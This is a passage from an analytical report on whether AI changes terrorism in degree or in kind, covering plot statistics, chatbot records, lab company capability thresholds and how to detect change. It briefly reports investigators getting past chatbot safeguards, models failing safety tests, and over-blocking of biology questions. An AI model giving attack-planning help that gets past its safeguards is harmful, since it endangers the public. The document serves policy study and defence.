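This could matter a good deal, judging by START's figures. Two-thirds of the plots involved a single person, but only 14 percent were by true lone wolves, who had no outside guidance and never met anyone they took for a fellow believer. Most people who meant to attack alone still talked to somebody, and that person was sometimes working for the FBI.

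True lone wolves succeeded much more often than other plotters. Of those whom START classes as definite or possible lone wolves, 63 percent had some success. That works out to 12 of 19, compared with 13 of the other 102 plots. If AI had let the plotters in half of those 102 cases do without any contacts, and they had then succeeded as often as the lone wolves, about 51 of all 121 plots would have had some success instead of 25.

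The real effect would probably be smaller. Lone wolves may succeed more often because they choose simpler attacks, and START found that shootings succeeded more often than bombings. The data also exclude people who planned an attack alone, told nobody and gave up, which makes lone wolves look more successful than they are.

Many plotters also talk for reasons other than needing help. Europol's *European Union Terrorism Situation and Trend Report 2026* (2026) describes an online network of violent groups, known as the Com, whose members often want status and recognition. In a separate case it describes, Italian police found knives and axes in a search and then arrested a 16-year-old who ran a messaging channel that encouraged violence against Jews and foreigners. Even if a chatbot had answered his questions, he would still have needed other people for an audience.

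So far, the European figures don't show defences failing. Of the 45 attacks in 2025, attackers completed 22, the authorities foiled 20, and three failed, according to the Irish Examiner's *Europol report warns of 'new phase' of terrorism hitting EU*. The total was down from 58 in 2024, although more plotters were using chatbots. The share foiled is much lower than START's, but the two aren't comparable, because Europol counts every ideology and relies on what each country classes as terrorism. Most of the European attackers also used simple methods, which give the police little time to notice anything.

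### Chatbots keep records

Someone who asks ChatGPT for help avoids a possible informant but sends the request to a company that can scan conversations, close accounts and report users to the police. Investigators can also obtain the records. According to CSIS, Indian investigators reportedly say in their charge sheet that the main accused in the 2025 Delhi bombing used YouTube and ChatGPT to learn how to make a rocket. The FBI also cited chat records in the Palm Springs case.

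Whether using chatbots makes plotters easier or harder to catch depends on what they would have done otherwise. For a plotter, asking a chatbot is safer than asking a stranger on an extremist forum, but less private than reading a library book. It may reveal more than a web search, because people explain to a chatbot what they are trying to do and why.

In Delhi and Palm Springs, the records helped investigators explain explosions after they happened. To prevent an attack, someone has to recognise the danger in time and act. In 2025, OpenAI's systems flagged a Canadian user's conversations about violence. The company closed the account, but it saw no sign of an imminent attack and didn't tell the police. In February 2026, that person killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. If companies reported every violent conversation, though, the police would receive many reports about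 people who weren't planning attacks, such as novelists and angry teenagers. Storing the conversations on a company's server also keeps them from family members, such as a grandmother who would have recognised the plan had it been written in a notebook.

None of this works if the user runs an open-weight model on their own machine, because the conversation never leaves that machine. CSIS counted 368,944 text-generating models on the sharing site Hugging Face in May 2026. Tech Against Terrorism found that models without safety controls seldom refuse requests.

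CSIS thinks the newest open-weight models are probably not far behind those of the large AI companies. People can use a closed model only through its developer or the developer's partners. If such a model becomes good enough to replace an experienced accomplice, the developer may have only a limited time to monitor everyone who uses that ability before open-weight models catch up.

In practice, the gap is wider for someone working in secret. The largest open models need much more computing power than a laptop has. A plotter could rent it, but the rental company would have a customer record. A smaller model that runs at home is more private but less capable. Most plotters in the known cases used ordinary commercial chatbots, and some will keep doing so out of carelessness, just as criminals still use ordinary phones. Careful plotters are more likely to switch to open models, especially as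 they learn from trials that chat records can be used to convict them.

Alexe (2026) writes in *From Lab Expertise to Chat Interface* that governments have looked for chemical and biological plots through visible signs, such as unusual purchases, suspicious laboratories and the movements of trained people. AI can hide the early learning but not the later physical work. Alexe's example is a doctor in Hyderabad, India, who allegedly tried to make the poison ricin in his apartment and had used a chatbot to research materials and suppliers. He also had a handler in the Islamic State's Afghan branch, two accomplices and a plan to smuggle weapons across the border, any of which could have given him away. Police stopped the plot in November 2025, before he had made any usable ricin.

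### AI in counter-terrorism

CSIS expects AI to help police find suspicious purchases, unusual journeys and odd payments, and to link different agencies' records. Software can already transcribe a phone call, translate it and give it a threat score. It can also follow vehicles in drone and satellite images, and search far more social media posts than analysts could read.

AI may help defenders most by connecting records, because governments have often received warnings and not followed them up. Before 9/11, the CIA knew that two of the future hijackers had entered the United States, but it didn't tell the FBI in time. In 2009, a Nigerian banker warned American officials about his son's extremism, and weeks later the son tried to blow up an airliner over Detroit. In both cases, a system that linked related reports could have helped without more surveillance, provided that somebody acted on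 the result.

Finding attackers among the whole population is much harder. *Predicting the descent into extremism and terrorism* (2025) proposes software that would track what people say over time and assess whether they are likely to become involved in terrorism. Suppose a country has 50 million adults, 500 of whom are planning attacks, and the software correctly classifies 99 percent of each group. It would flag 495 of the plotters and about 500,000 innocent people. Only about one in a thousand of those flagged would be a plotter, and no police force could investigate them all.

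The same software would be far more useful if the police applied it only to people already reported to them. If there were 10,000 such people and 100 were planning attacks, it would flag 99 plotters and 99 innocent people. AI is therefore likely to help more with sorting leads than with finding them, and it would still depend on relatives, shopkeepers and informants for those leads.

False alarms waste time, and someone whom the software wrongly flags might also lose a visa or face a police search. CSIS warns that officials may trust a computer's score even when the evidence behind it is weak, and that governments may accept weaker evidence against foreigners at the border than against citizens. It is even more worried that surveillance meant for terrorists will become a means of political control. Britain's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, in a report published by the UK government,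 expects questions about police use of AI to infer people's emotions. Such a system may mistake a nervous traveller for a guilty one.

### When one success is enough

If the police stop four bombings in five, the fifth is a tragedy, but the other four didn't happen, and the benefit is in proportion to the effort. This isn't true of a contagious disease, because one release can infect people everywhere. Suppose five people each make an attempt that would start a pandemic if nobody stopped it:

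| Share of attempts stopped | Bombings that go ahead, out of 100 | Chance that at least one of five pandemic attempts goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20 | 67% |
| 95% | 5 | 23% |
| 99% | 1 | 5% |

A police force that stopped 95 percent of bombings would be doing very well, but the same success rate against five attempted pandemics would leave a nearly one in four chance that at least one succeeded. Bostrom's case for extremely intensive surveillance rests on this problem. Some defences against disease, however, work without anyone identifying the attacker beforehand.

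The earliest defence is screening DNA orders. Laboratories usually buy synthetic DNA from specialist companies, many of which compare each order with the sequences of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. Screening works even if the customer learned everything from a private chatbot. But many countries don't require it, so an attacker can look for a company that doesn't check.

AI can help both attackers and defenders. In 2025, Microsoft researchers reported in the journal *Science* that AI design tools could alter toxins so that screening software often missed them. Developers updated the software, which then caught about 97 percent of the designs most likely to work. The defenders did well partly because they found the weakness first and had time to fix it.

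If screening fails, the next defence is to notice the outbreak early. Doctors may report unusual illnesses, and laboratories can test sewage for known viruses. Some laboratories can also read all the genetic material in a sample, and so find viruses nobody was looking for. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) warns that AI-designed diseases could evade detection and resist treatment. This broader testing would make evasion harder, but it is expensive, and few places do it routinely.

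Vaccines take longer to test and manufacture than to design. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus that causes COVID-19 in January 2020, and the American company Moderna designed its vaccine in about two days. Britain began giving the public a fully tested vaccine, made by Pfizer and BioNTech, that December. Trials and manufacturing took up most of the time in between. A better AI could improve the design, but it can't shorten the wait to see whether vaccinated people fall ill. The need for physical work therefore limits how much AI can help defenders, as it does for attackers.

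Governments and CEPI, an international vaccine coalition, want to cut the time to 100 days. That may still be too slow. Suppose 100 people have a new disease when scientists identify it, and the number of infections doubles every five days. After 100 days, there will have been 20 doublings:

100 × 2²⁰ ≈ 105 million infections

If masks, cleaner air and fewer gatherings slowed the doubling of cases to every ten days, there would be only about 100,000. Getting the vaccine in 50 days instead of 100 would have the same effect. Real epidemics slow down as people become immune or stay at home, but the comparison shows why a vaccine isn't enough by itself. *Delay, Detect, Defend* recommends better protective equipment and lights that kill germs in the air, which would work even against a disease nobody had seen before. Governments would need to have both in place before an attack, and the attacker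 can choose when that happens.

### Attackers and defenders

AI probably won't much change knife and vehicle attacks or the defence against them. These attacks take little skill or preparation, so attackers would gain little from a chatbot, and police have little evidence to find beforehand. Barriers around crowded places protect people whether or not the driver used AI.

Whether police can keep detecting bomb plots depends on how they find them. Informants and undercover officers have fewer chances to discover a plot when plotters ask AI for help instead of other people. But someone still has to buy the materials, store them and test the device, and *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* points out that AI agents can't yet get past the checks on chemical purchases. If fewer plotters talk to other people, the police will have to rely more on shops and suppliers, which exposed few of the plots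 in START's data. AI could therefore make bomb plots substantially harder to detect without causing a general collapse in detection.

Defenders have a better chance against computer attacks, because the owner of a system can use the same models as attackers to find and fix its weaknesses before anyone exploits them. Large companies will benefit first. A small hospital with old software and no security staff may be worse off, since attackers will have better tools before it has installed the fixes.

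It is harder to judge whether defences are keeping pace with drones. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* notes that in Ukraine, cheap drones and constant surveillance inflict ruinous losses on massed attacks by armoured vehicles, which arguably favours the defending army. A crowd at a football match doesn't have that advantage. The organisers could jam a drone's radio link, but this wouldn't stop a drone that steers itself, and shooting it down could endanger the people below.

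## How AI companies and governments act on the distinction

Leading AI companies have written a version of the distinction between degree and kind into their rules. They publish policies with capability thresholds, levels of AI ability at which a company has said it will apply stronger safeguards. The policies began as voluntary promises, but GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that they became a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union.

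### A lower and an upper threshold

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "High" threshold if it significantly increases existing risks of severe harm, and the "Critical" threshold if it creates a meaningful risk of a "qualitatively new threat vector". OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* summarizes High as capability that could "amplify existing pathways" to severe harm and Critical as capability that could open "unprecedented new pathways". The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) draws a similar line between known and novel weapons, which Anthropic calls CB-1 and CB-2.

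| | Lower threshold | Upper threshold |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat with no human involved |
| Anthropic | Significantly helps people with, say, a science degree to make and use a weapon that could be catastrophic | Replaces a world-leading specialist for a well-funded team developing a new weapon that could do as much harm as COVID-19 |

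As of September 2025, Google DeepMind's framework had only one threshold for the misuse of CBRN knowledge. A model would cross it by giving people with low to medium resources enough help to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale.

A novice who could make a biological weapon would be a new actor, which is a change in kind even if the weapon is old, although OpenAI's description of its High threshold sounds like a change in degree. The upper thresholds concern new acts and new scale, so a model could change terrorism in kind without coming near the threshold that OpenAI reserves for unprecedented threats.

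The companies also use different baselines. OpenAI compares a model's help to novices with the tools available in 2021, while Anthropic's test for novel weapons uses a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Using a fixed date helps avoid overlooking small increases in risk that add up from one model to the next. Neither company has a full threshold for nuclear or radiological weapons. OpenAI lists them as a subject for further research, and Anthropic's weapons thresholds cover only chemistry and biology.

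If a model reaches High, OpenAI must have strong safeguards in place before releasing it. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has worked out what safeguards would be enough. Anthropic's first policy also included a promise to pause, according to GovAI. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it will do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it says it can't commit to the industry-wide measures alone. It argues that if careful companies paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development.

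### Which thresholds the models have reached

OpenAI and Anthropic treat their best models as past the lower biological threshold, but neither says it has proved this. In 2025, OpenAI applied its High safeguards to ChatGPT agent, which can use a web browser and run software, although it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice. It did the same for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives results for four tests of laboratory problem-solving, with a threshold for each based on how well experts do:

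| Test | Threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology problems | 31% | 56% | 63% |
| Errors in published methods | 54% | 41% | 45% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63% | 90% |
| Errors in unpublished methods | 36% | 48% | 63% |

Astra passed three of the four tests, but it passed the one on tacit knowledge only because OpenAI counts refusals as correct, in case the model could have given the right answer. OpenAI suspects that two of the tests have become too easy to be useful. It rates the model High as a precaution, and says that laboratory trials with people might change that rating. This reservation is sensible, because the novices in Active Site's trial gained much less from AI than such scores would suggest.

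Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as past its lower threshold in June 2026. According to *Behold Mythos!*, the company found it "difficult to say" whether people with undergraduate-level knowledge could use the model to make such weapons. In August 2025, Google said Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached an early-warning level for CBRN, set below the threshold itself.

By contrast, Anthropic has placed models below the upper threshold despite doubts. It called this judgement much less clear for Mythos 5 than for earlier models, and added that without safeguards Mythos 5 "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It placed the later Mythos 5.1 below the threshold "with some uncertainty".

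According to *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on Anthropic's earlier policy, the threshold covered any model that could "significantly help threat actors", such as a moderately funded team with expert support, produce a novel weapon. In May 2026, Anthropic (2026) revised the threshold "to better track the threat model of concern", and a model now has to replace scarce expertise to meet it. The blogger thezvi objects in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the new wording leaves out other ways a model could help. Under the old wording, Anthropic's statement about Mythos 5 would have come close to an admission that the model had crossed the threshold, though whether it had would also have depended on how destructive the weapons were.

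There is a good argument for the change, however. Almost any useful research tool helps experts, so a model may cross a threshold based on significant help without making anything new possible. The new wording is closer to a test for a change in kind. But the change would have been more convincing if Anthropic had made it well before it had a model near the threshold.

OpenAI has announced that one model, Astra, crossed its upper "Critical" threshold for computer attacks, but not for biology. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, and paused internal work on the model that didn't meet stricter security rules. Four weeks later, it concluded that Astra was Critical and released it with stronger protections. By OpenAI's definition, a widely available model therefore already has an ability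 that could open an unprecedented route to severe harm. In biology, Astra scored below the Critical mark on all four of OpenAI's current tests. OpenAI set three of those marks partly by surveying 14 outside experts, and says the marks were difficult to choose.

### Why bombs and guns have no threshold

OpenAI closely tracks a danger only if it meets five criteria. The harm must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Very few attacks with conventional weapons come near that. "New" means that the same attacker couldn't have caused the same harm at the same scale and cost with the tools of 2021. A bombing by a teenager who couldn't have planned it in 2021 might meet that criterion, so conventional attacks are excluded mostly because they aren't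 severe enough.

The law has a similar emphasis. California's act, passed in 2025, sets a lower bar of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from one incident. But it covers expert-level help with CBRN weapons, AI systems that commit serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, and systems that escape their developer's control. A chatbot that helped someone plan an ordinary bombing probably wouldn't be covered. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a second framework to show how it meets California's law and the EU's code of practice. The main risks the framework lists are cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

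Juelich and Tech Against Terrorism start from what terrorists do now rather than the worst they might do. Juelich writes that the US government is "slowly waking up" to the risk from a technology that terrorist groups recognised as useful long ago. The interviews with former Boko Haram members and Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark both support a serious objection to the thresholds, that the strictest protections guard against attacks that have hardly ever happened, while groups that kill people every week get help with ordinary weapons. A thousand attacks that each killed five people would kill 5,000 people in total, but none would come close to meeting OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

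OpenAI responds that it set a high threshold so that the worst risks get proportionate attention, and that its other safeguards deal with lesser harms. It tests how its models respond to requests for help with violent attacks, and reports that Astra handles them more safely than its predecessor. But earlier in 2026, GAO's investigators got past the safeguards of all four chatbots they tried, so these other protections clearly needed improvement.

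A public standard may be a better remedy than a new threshold. It would set how reliably a model must refuse requests to plan a conventional attack, and how quickly its developer must act when a user keeps trying. Thresholds are useful for abilities that models don't have yet, and GAO's results suggest that the leading chatbots can already plan such an attack.

### What each mistake would cost

If governments and companies treat AI as a change in kind and it turns out to be one of degree, they will have spent money and officials' time on unlikely attacks and restricted people who have nothing to do with terrorism. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85 percent in August 2026 to reduce false alarms. It continued to block subjects such as virology and toxicology, which are useful for both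 medicine and weapons.

CSIS warns that excessive restrictions could weaken democracies against authoritarian competitors. If governments adopted the kind of surveillance that Bostrom considers necessary once mass destruction becomes easy, everyone would lose some freedom, perhaps permanently.

This mistake can also reinforce itself. The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described an "availability cascade", in which a belief seems more plausible the more often people hear it, and so more people repeat it. Concern can grow this way even when nobody has learned anything new about what terrorists can do. For example, a researcher warns about AI and bioweapons, and a newspaper reports the warning. A politician quotes the newspaper, and a company adds a test in response. The researcher then cites the test as evidence that even the industry is worried.

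The Coventry scholars who expect a change in degree fear that a cascade of alarm about AI could push governments into useless or harmful measures, as they think earlier alarms about weapons of mass destruction did. Company thresholds could contribute to this alarm. OpenAI's precautionary rating means the company isn't sure whether ChatGPT helps people make bioweapons, but a headline could easily present the rating as a discovery that it does.

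Warnings about chemical and biological weapons also reach terrorists. In 1999, Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led al-Qaeda, wrote that the group had become aware of these weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make.

A belief that spreads through an availability cascade may still be true. Warnings about COVID-19 spread in much the same way in early 2020, and they were right. So we can't dismiss concern about AI just because people repeat it.

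The opposite mistake is to treat a change in kind as one of degree. The main danger is that nobody may notice this mistake until a catastrophe has happened, because the attack statistics would look the same as before in any year without one. By then, it would be too late to withdraw an open-weight model or start stockpiling protective equipment. OpenAI acknowledges this problem and says that new risks may require significant safeguards against harms that have never occurred.

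### Comparing frequent attacks with a rare catastrophe

Suppose AI leads to ten extra attacks a year, each of which kills five people:

10 × 5 = 50 deaths a year

Now suppose it also adds a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 of an attack that kills a million people:

1/1,000 × 1,000,000 = 1,000 expected deaths a year

The rare catastrophe is twenty times as bad on average as the ordinary attacks, even though it would probably not happen in our lifetimes. The ordinary attacks would be worse on average only if the chance of the catastrophe were below 1 in 20,000.

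The comparison therefore depends on whether the added chance is above or below 1 in 20,000 a year, and nobody can measure that directly. The chance of going fifty years without such an attack would be 95 percent if the true figure were 1 in 1,000 and 99.8 percent if it were 1 in 20,000, so fifty years without one would barely help us tell which figure was right.

Expert opinion doesn't settle the question either. In Parry and colleagues' survey, a quarter of the forecasters at first put the total risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 1 in 20,000 or less, while another quarter put it at 1 in 100 or more. AI would account for only part of that risk.

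This sort of arithmetic can also justify almost anything. If the imagined attack killed a billion people, it would outweigh the ten ordinary attacks even at a chance of 1 in 20 million, and no one can tell such a small probability from zero. One safeguard is to compare what measures would achieve instead of comparing the dangers. For example, a programme that prevented all ten ordinary attacks would save 50 lives a year. A programme that cut the 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe by only 1 percent would save 10 on average, so the first would be better value at the same price, even though the catastrophe is the larger danger. If the second programme halved the chance, it would save 500 on average.

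### Measures both sides can support

Some measures make sense whether AI changes terrorism in degree or in kind. CSIS expects only a change in degree, but it still wants government support for testing. It also thinks AI companies should have some obligation to build safeguards against dangerous chemical and biological agents, with an independent body to test and audit them. The aim would be to help companies improve their safeguards, not to punish them. Someone who fears a change in kind would want the same measures, probably sooner.

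Defences against disease, such as cleaner indoor air and faster vaccine development, are another example. They would save lives in a natural pandemic, so money spent on them wouldn't be wasted even if no terrorist ever tried to start a pandemic.

Companies can also reduce the harm of being too cautious by giving different users different access. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model offered under two names. Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations doing beneficial biomedical or security work can apply for Mythos. A vaccine laboratory can then get help that a stranger can't. Vetting can miss people like Bruce Ivins, who had a trusted position in biodefence, and it does nothing about open-weight models. But it restricts science much less than refusing everybody would.

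For conventional attacks, CSIS recommends permanent arrangements for AI companies and governments to share information, assess threats and coordinate in a crisis. These arrangements would be useful against both bomb and biological plots, provided they came with the judicial review and public oversight that CSIS also asks for.

People are much less likely to agree on measures that are worthwhile only if the danger is very large. Banning the most capable open-weight models would take useful tools from millions of people, and halting AI development would delay its benefits to medicine. Someone who puts the added chance of catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 a year might accept those losses, but someone who puts it at 1 in 1 million would have little reason to.

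## What evidence would tell the two apart

Someone who puts the added chance of catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 a year and someone who puts it at 1 in 1 million can settle their disagreement only by finding something that one of them expects to see and the other doesn't. A rise in terrorism wouldn't do, because both expect AI to make attacks somewhat more common. The predictions differ more clearly if we take each kind of change separately:

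| Change in kind | What we would see if it were happening | What we would see if AI brought only a change in degree | Where the data would come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| New acts | An attack by a method no non-state actor had managed before, with an identifiable contribution from AI | Familiar methods, used more often or more skilfully | Forensic reports, court files |
| New actors | Untrained people working alone complete attacks that used to take a cell or an expert | Untrained people still use knives, cars and guns, and experienced attackers gain at least as much from AI as beginners | Court files, plot databases, laboratory trials |
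| New scale | A larger share of attacks kill hundreds or thousands of people | More attacks, but the same share of them are very deadly | Worldwide attack databases, plus trials and risk models for catastrophes that haven't happened |
| Failed defences | The share of plots that police stop falls in several countries, and informants and tips expose fewer of them | More plots, but police stop about the same share | Plot databases, court files, police statistics |

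One well-documented attack would be enough to establish a new act. The other changes concern how often something happens, so a single case proves little. The Oslo bomber built a complicated device alone in 2011 without AI, so another attacker like him would be evidence of new actors only if such attackers were becoming more common.

The change to look for is lone attackers succeeding at complicated attacks. Counting lone attackers wouldn't help much. According to AAP's *Global terrorism falls to a decade low but Western fatalities surge*, they have carried out 93 percent of fatal terrorist attacks in the West since 2015, so their share can hardly rise. They are also already three times as likely as groups to go through with an attack.

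### Using a chatbot and gaining from it

A plotter's use of a chatbot doesn't show that the chatbot made them capable of an attack, any more than having a phone does. Almost all plotters now have phones, and chatbots are becoming just as common. If 10 percent of plotters used a chatbot in 2024 and 80 percent do in 2030, cases of "AI-assisted terrorism" will have risen eightfold with no change in the number of plots, their methods or their success rate.

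Comparing plotters who used chatbots with plotters who didn't is better, but still unreliable. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that people who choose to use AI may do better for other reasons, such as stronger motivation. A plotter who questions a chatbot every evening for a month is probably more determined than one who picks up a kitchen knife after an argument, and might have got further even without the chatbot.

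The cases that researchers can study are also mostly failures. Hegghammer and Ketchley (2023), in *Plots, attacks, and the measurement of terrorism*, found that common ways of studying the causes of terrorism can give different results depending on whether researchers count plots or completed attacks. They consider plots the more complete measure. But a collection made up largely of foiled plots can hide the effect of AI. Imagine 100 plotters with chatbots and 100 without, and suppose that chatbots double the chance of success:

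| | Succeed | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| With a chatbot | 40 | 60 |
| Without a chatbot | 20 | 80 |

Chatbot users make up two-thirds of the successes but only 43 percent of the failures. A researcher who looked only at the failures might conclude that chatbots weren't much use. Foiled plotters may also differ from successful ones. *American Jihadi Terrorism* reports that civil liberties groups suspect that people who plan attacks alongside informants have little in common with real terrorists.

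A model's answer is even further from an attack. Three in five models failed the safety test that CBS News reported, but nobody tried to act on their answers. Peppin and colleagues criticise a 2023 study in which students without scientific training asked chatbots about planning a biological attack. Its researchers concluded that such models would make pandemic agents widely accessible, but they had no comparison group that tried the same exercise with only the internet.

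### How long a change takes to show

The absence of attacks is weak evidence if they were rare to begin with. Suppose a kind of attack happens once a decade on average, and AI doubles the rate. Over a century, we would expect twenty attacks instead of ten. But attacks come irregularly, so the old rate would sometimes produce twelve or thirteen by chance. To keep the risk of a false alarm below the conventional 5 percent, we would need to see at least 16 attacks before concluding that the rate had risen. The doubled rate would produce that many about 84 percent of the time. Researchers usually aim for an 80 percent chance of detection, so they would need about a century of data to detect the doubling.

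The calculation depends on the expected number of attacks, not on the number of years. An attack that happens twenty times a year reaches ten in six months. Large changes also show up much faster than small ones:

| Usual rate | Change | Time needed to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Once a decade | Doubles | About 100 years |
| Once a decade | Rises tenfold | About 3 years |
| Once a decade | Rises a hundredfold | Within about a year |
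| Twenty times a year | Doubles | About 6 months |

If the rate rose a hundredfold, we would expect ten attacks a year. Even two in one year would be convincing, because at the old rate we would see two or more in a year only about once in two centuries.

ChatGPT is four years old. For a kind of attack that happens once a decade on average, the chance of four years without one is 67 percent. At double that rate the chance is 45 percent, so four quiet years are only weak evidence against a doubling. At ten times the rate it is less than 2 percent, so they are good evidence against a tenfold rise that began with ChatGPT. They are much weaker evidence against a tenfold rise that began with last year's models, because even at that rate the chance of a single year without an attack is 37 percent.

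Counting epidemics would take too long to be a practical test. Righetti's estimated rise in the risk from lone attackers, from 0.15 to about 1 percent a year, would take roughly 400 years to detect this way. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity. The median specialist put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI gained several hypothetical abilities. That increase would take nearly as long to detect.

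Scholars of war have also struggled for decades to tell whether a change in the record reflects a change in the underlying risk. A large war between states began about every six years between 1823 and 1939, but only about every thirteen years between 1940 and 2003. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, simulated histories in which the underlying risk never changed, and found that most of them contained a stretch at least as peaceful as the later period. The calm, which many people see as a lasting change, would have to continue for about another century before we could distinguish it from luck.

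Real data on terrorism are messier than these calculations assume. *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2014) cites research showing that attacks come in clusters. If each attack prompted one imitation, we would have to count pairs instead of attacks, and a doubling would take twice as long to detect. The past can also be a poor guide to rare events. Three American presidents were assassinated in the forty years after 1864, but a forecaster in 1864 who relied only on history would have expected none, because no president had been assassinated before.

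We also need to know the rate of biological attacks before AI, and published counts disagree. *A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Weapons by Violent Non-State Actors* records 123 events involving biological agents between 1990 and 2020, or about four a year. *From pandemics to preparedness* gives 33 terrorist attacks with such agents between 1970 and 2019, or about two every three years. Anyone who used the lower figure as the old rate but counted new cases by the first paper's broader definition would find a sixfold increase even if nothing had changed. Deadly attacks are rarer still. Of 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014 that *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* discusses, only the 2001 anthrax letters killed anyone.

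A rapid change in terrorism may have nothing to do with AI. According to *Changing patterns in chemical terrorism 1970–2021*, chemical attacks rose to 32 in 2016 and then fell to between three and five a year in 2020 and 2021, all before ChatGPT came out.

### One attack can dominate the record

Deaths are an even noisier measure than attacks. *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* (Clauset, Young and Gleditsch, 2007) examined 9,101 deadly attacks since 1968. The average attack killed 4.35 people, but the attack on New York on 11 September 2001 killed 2,749, about 7 percent of all the deaths in the data. The distribution is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are much more common than in a distribution such as human height.

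Among attacks that killed at least 12 people, the number of deaths closely followed a rule known as a power law:

share of attacks that kill at least *x* people ∝ 1 / *x*^1.38

Of the attacks that kill at least 100 people, about one in 24 can therefore be expected to kill at least 1,000.

With such a distribution, one event can change the average enormously. The data included only 19 chemical or biological attacks, which killed or injured an average of 274 people each. Without the sarin attack on the Tokyo subway, the average is 11. Clauset and colleagues caution that the figure for Tokyo, more than 5,000, is too high, but any plausible figure would still exceed the total for the other 18 attacks.

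Even a record-breaking attack may not mean that terrorism has changed. 9/11 killed nearly six times as many people as the next deadliest attack. Yet Clauset and Woodard (2012), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, fitted several curves to data on the other attacks and estimated an 11 to 35 percent chance of at least one attack that large between 1968 and 2007. If an attack using AI killed twice as many people as 9/11, we couldn't conclude from the death toll alone that terrorism had changed. The power law implies that an attack killing a million people should be thousands of times rarer than another 9/11, so one would be stronger evidence of a change, but it would come too late to be of much use.

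The mix of attacks is more informative. Deadly attacks rose about 20-fold between 1999 and 2006, largely because of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, while the share that killed ten or more people stayed at around 8 percent. This was a change in degree, which can still be very dangerous. Clauset and Woodard estimated a 19 to 46 percent chance of another attack the size of 9/11 within ten years if there were 2,000 deadly attacks a year, and a 64 to 94 percent chance if there were 10,000.

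If AI were making attacks deadlier as well as more common, the share of deadly attacks that kill ten or more people should rise above 8 percent. About 120 deadly attacks would be enough to detect a doubling, since we would normally expect ten of them to kill that many. IEP's *2026 Global Terrorism Index Briefing* (2026) counts 2,944 terrorist incidents and 5,582 deaths worldwide in 2025, so data on ordinary attacks are plentiful. It would still take decades to establish whether the share killing thousands had doubled.

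### What the attacker could have done without AI

Most collections of cases record what the attacker did with AI but not how far the same person would have got without it. Court files are a good place to look for evidence of this. Kaplan (2012), in *Estimating the Duration of Jihadi Terror Plots in the United States*, used indictments and affidavits to estimate when each plot began, and from that how long plots usually last. Researchers could use newer files in the same way to record each plotter's training, accomplices, money and materials, what a chatbot told them, and whether they had already found it elsewhere.

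A researcher who knows that a bomber used ChatGPT may give it too much credit. To avoid this, a study could show assessors only each plotter's background and aims, with every mention of AI removed, and ask them to predict how far the plotter would get. If chatbot users regularly got further than predicted and other plotters didn't, AI would probably be the reason. The study would need plots without AI for comparison, including some from before 2022, which ICCT's collection doesn't have.

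Researchers could also compare the length of plots with and without AI. GAO's investigators thought chatbots had cut weeks of planning to hours, and a shorter plot gives the police less time to discover it. But a chat log shows exactly when someone asked their first question, whereas Kaplan could establish only the earliest and latest dates a plot might have begun. For a fair comparison, researchers would have to date all the plots from the same kinds of evidence.

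The main obstacle to detecting failed defences is that each country has few plots. If police normally stop 80 percent of plots, we would need about 35 plots to detect a fall to 60 percent. START found 121 jihadist plots in the United States over 25 years, and at that rate 35 plots would take about seven years to accumulate. START's project also covers 314 plots in allied countries, and pooling these with the American plots would shorten the time to about two years.

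Insurgents rarely stand trial, so court files contain little about them. Researchers will have to rely on interviews like Juelich's, preferably including some with members of comparable groups that didn't use AI.

### Comparing different kinds of attack

If AI matters, attacks that take skill should change more than attacks that don't. Knife attacks are a useful comparison because almost anyone can carry one out without advice. Suppose a country's knife attacks rise from 100 to 120 a year while its successful bombings rise from 20 to 36. If a general increase in violence had raised both by the same 20%, there would have been 24 bombings. Something else, possibly AI, would have to explain the other 12.

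This method controls for causes that affect all terrorism, such as a war that angers people everywhere, but not for causes that affect only bombings, such as a new source of explosives. It can also exaggerate the effect if people who would have used knives switch to bombs, because each switch means one fewer knife attack as well as one more bombing. But if the people who switched had no training, the switch would be important evidence of new actors.

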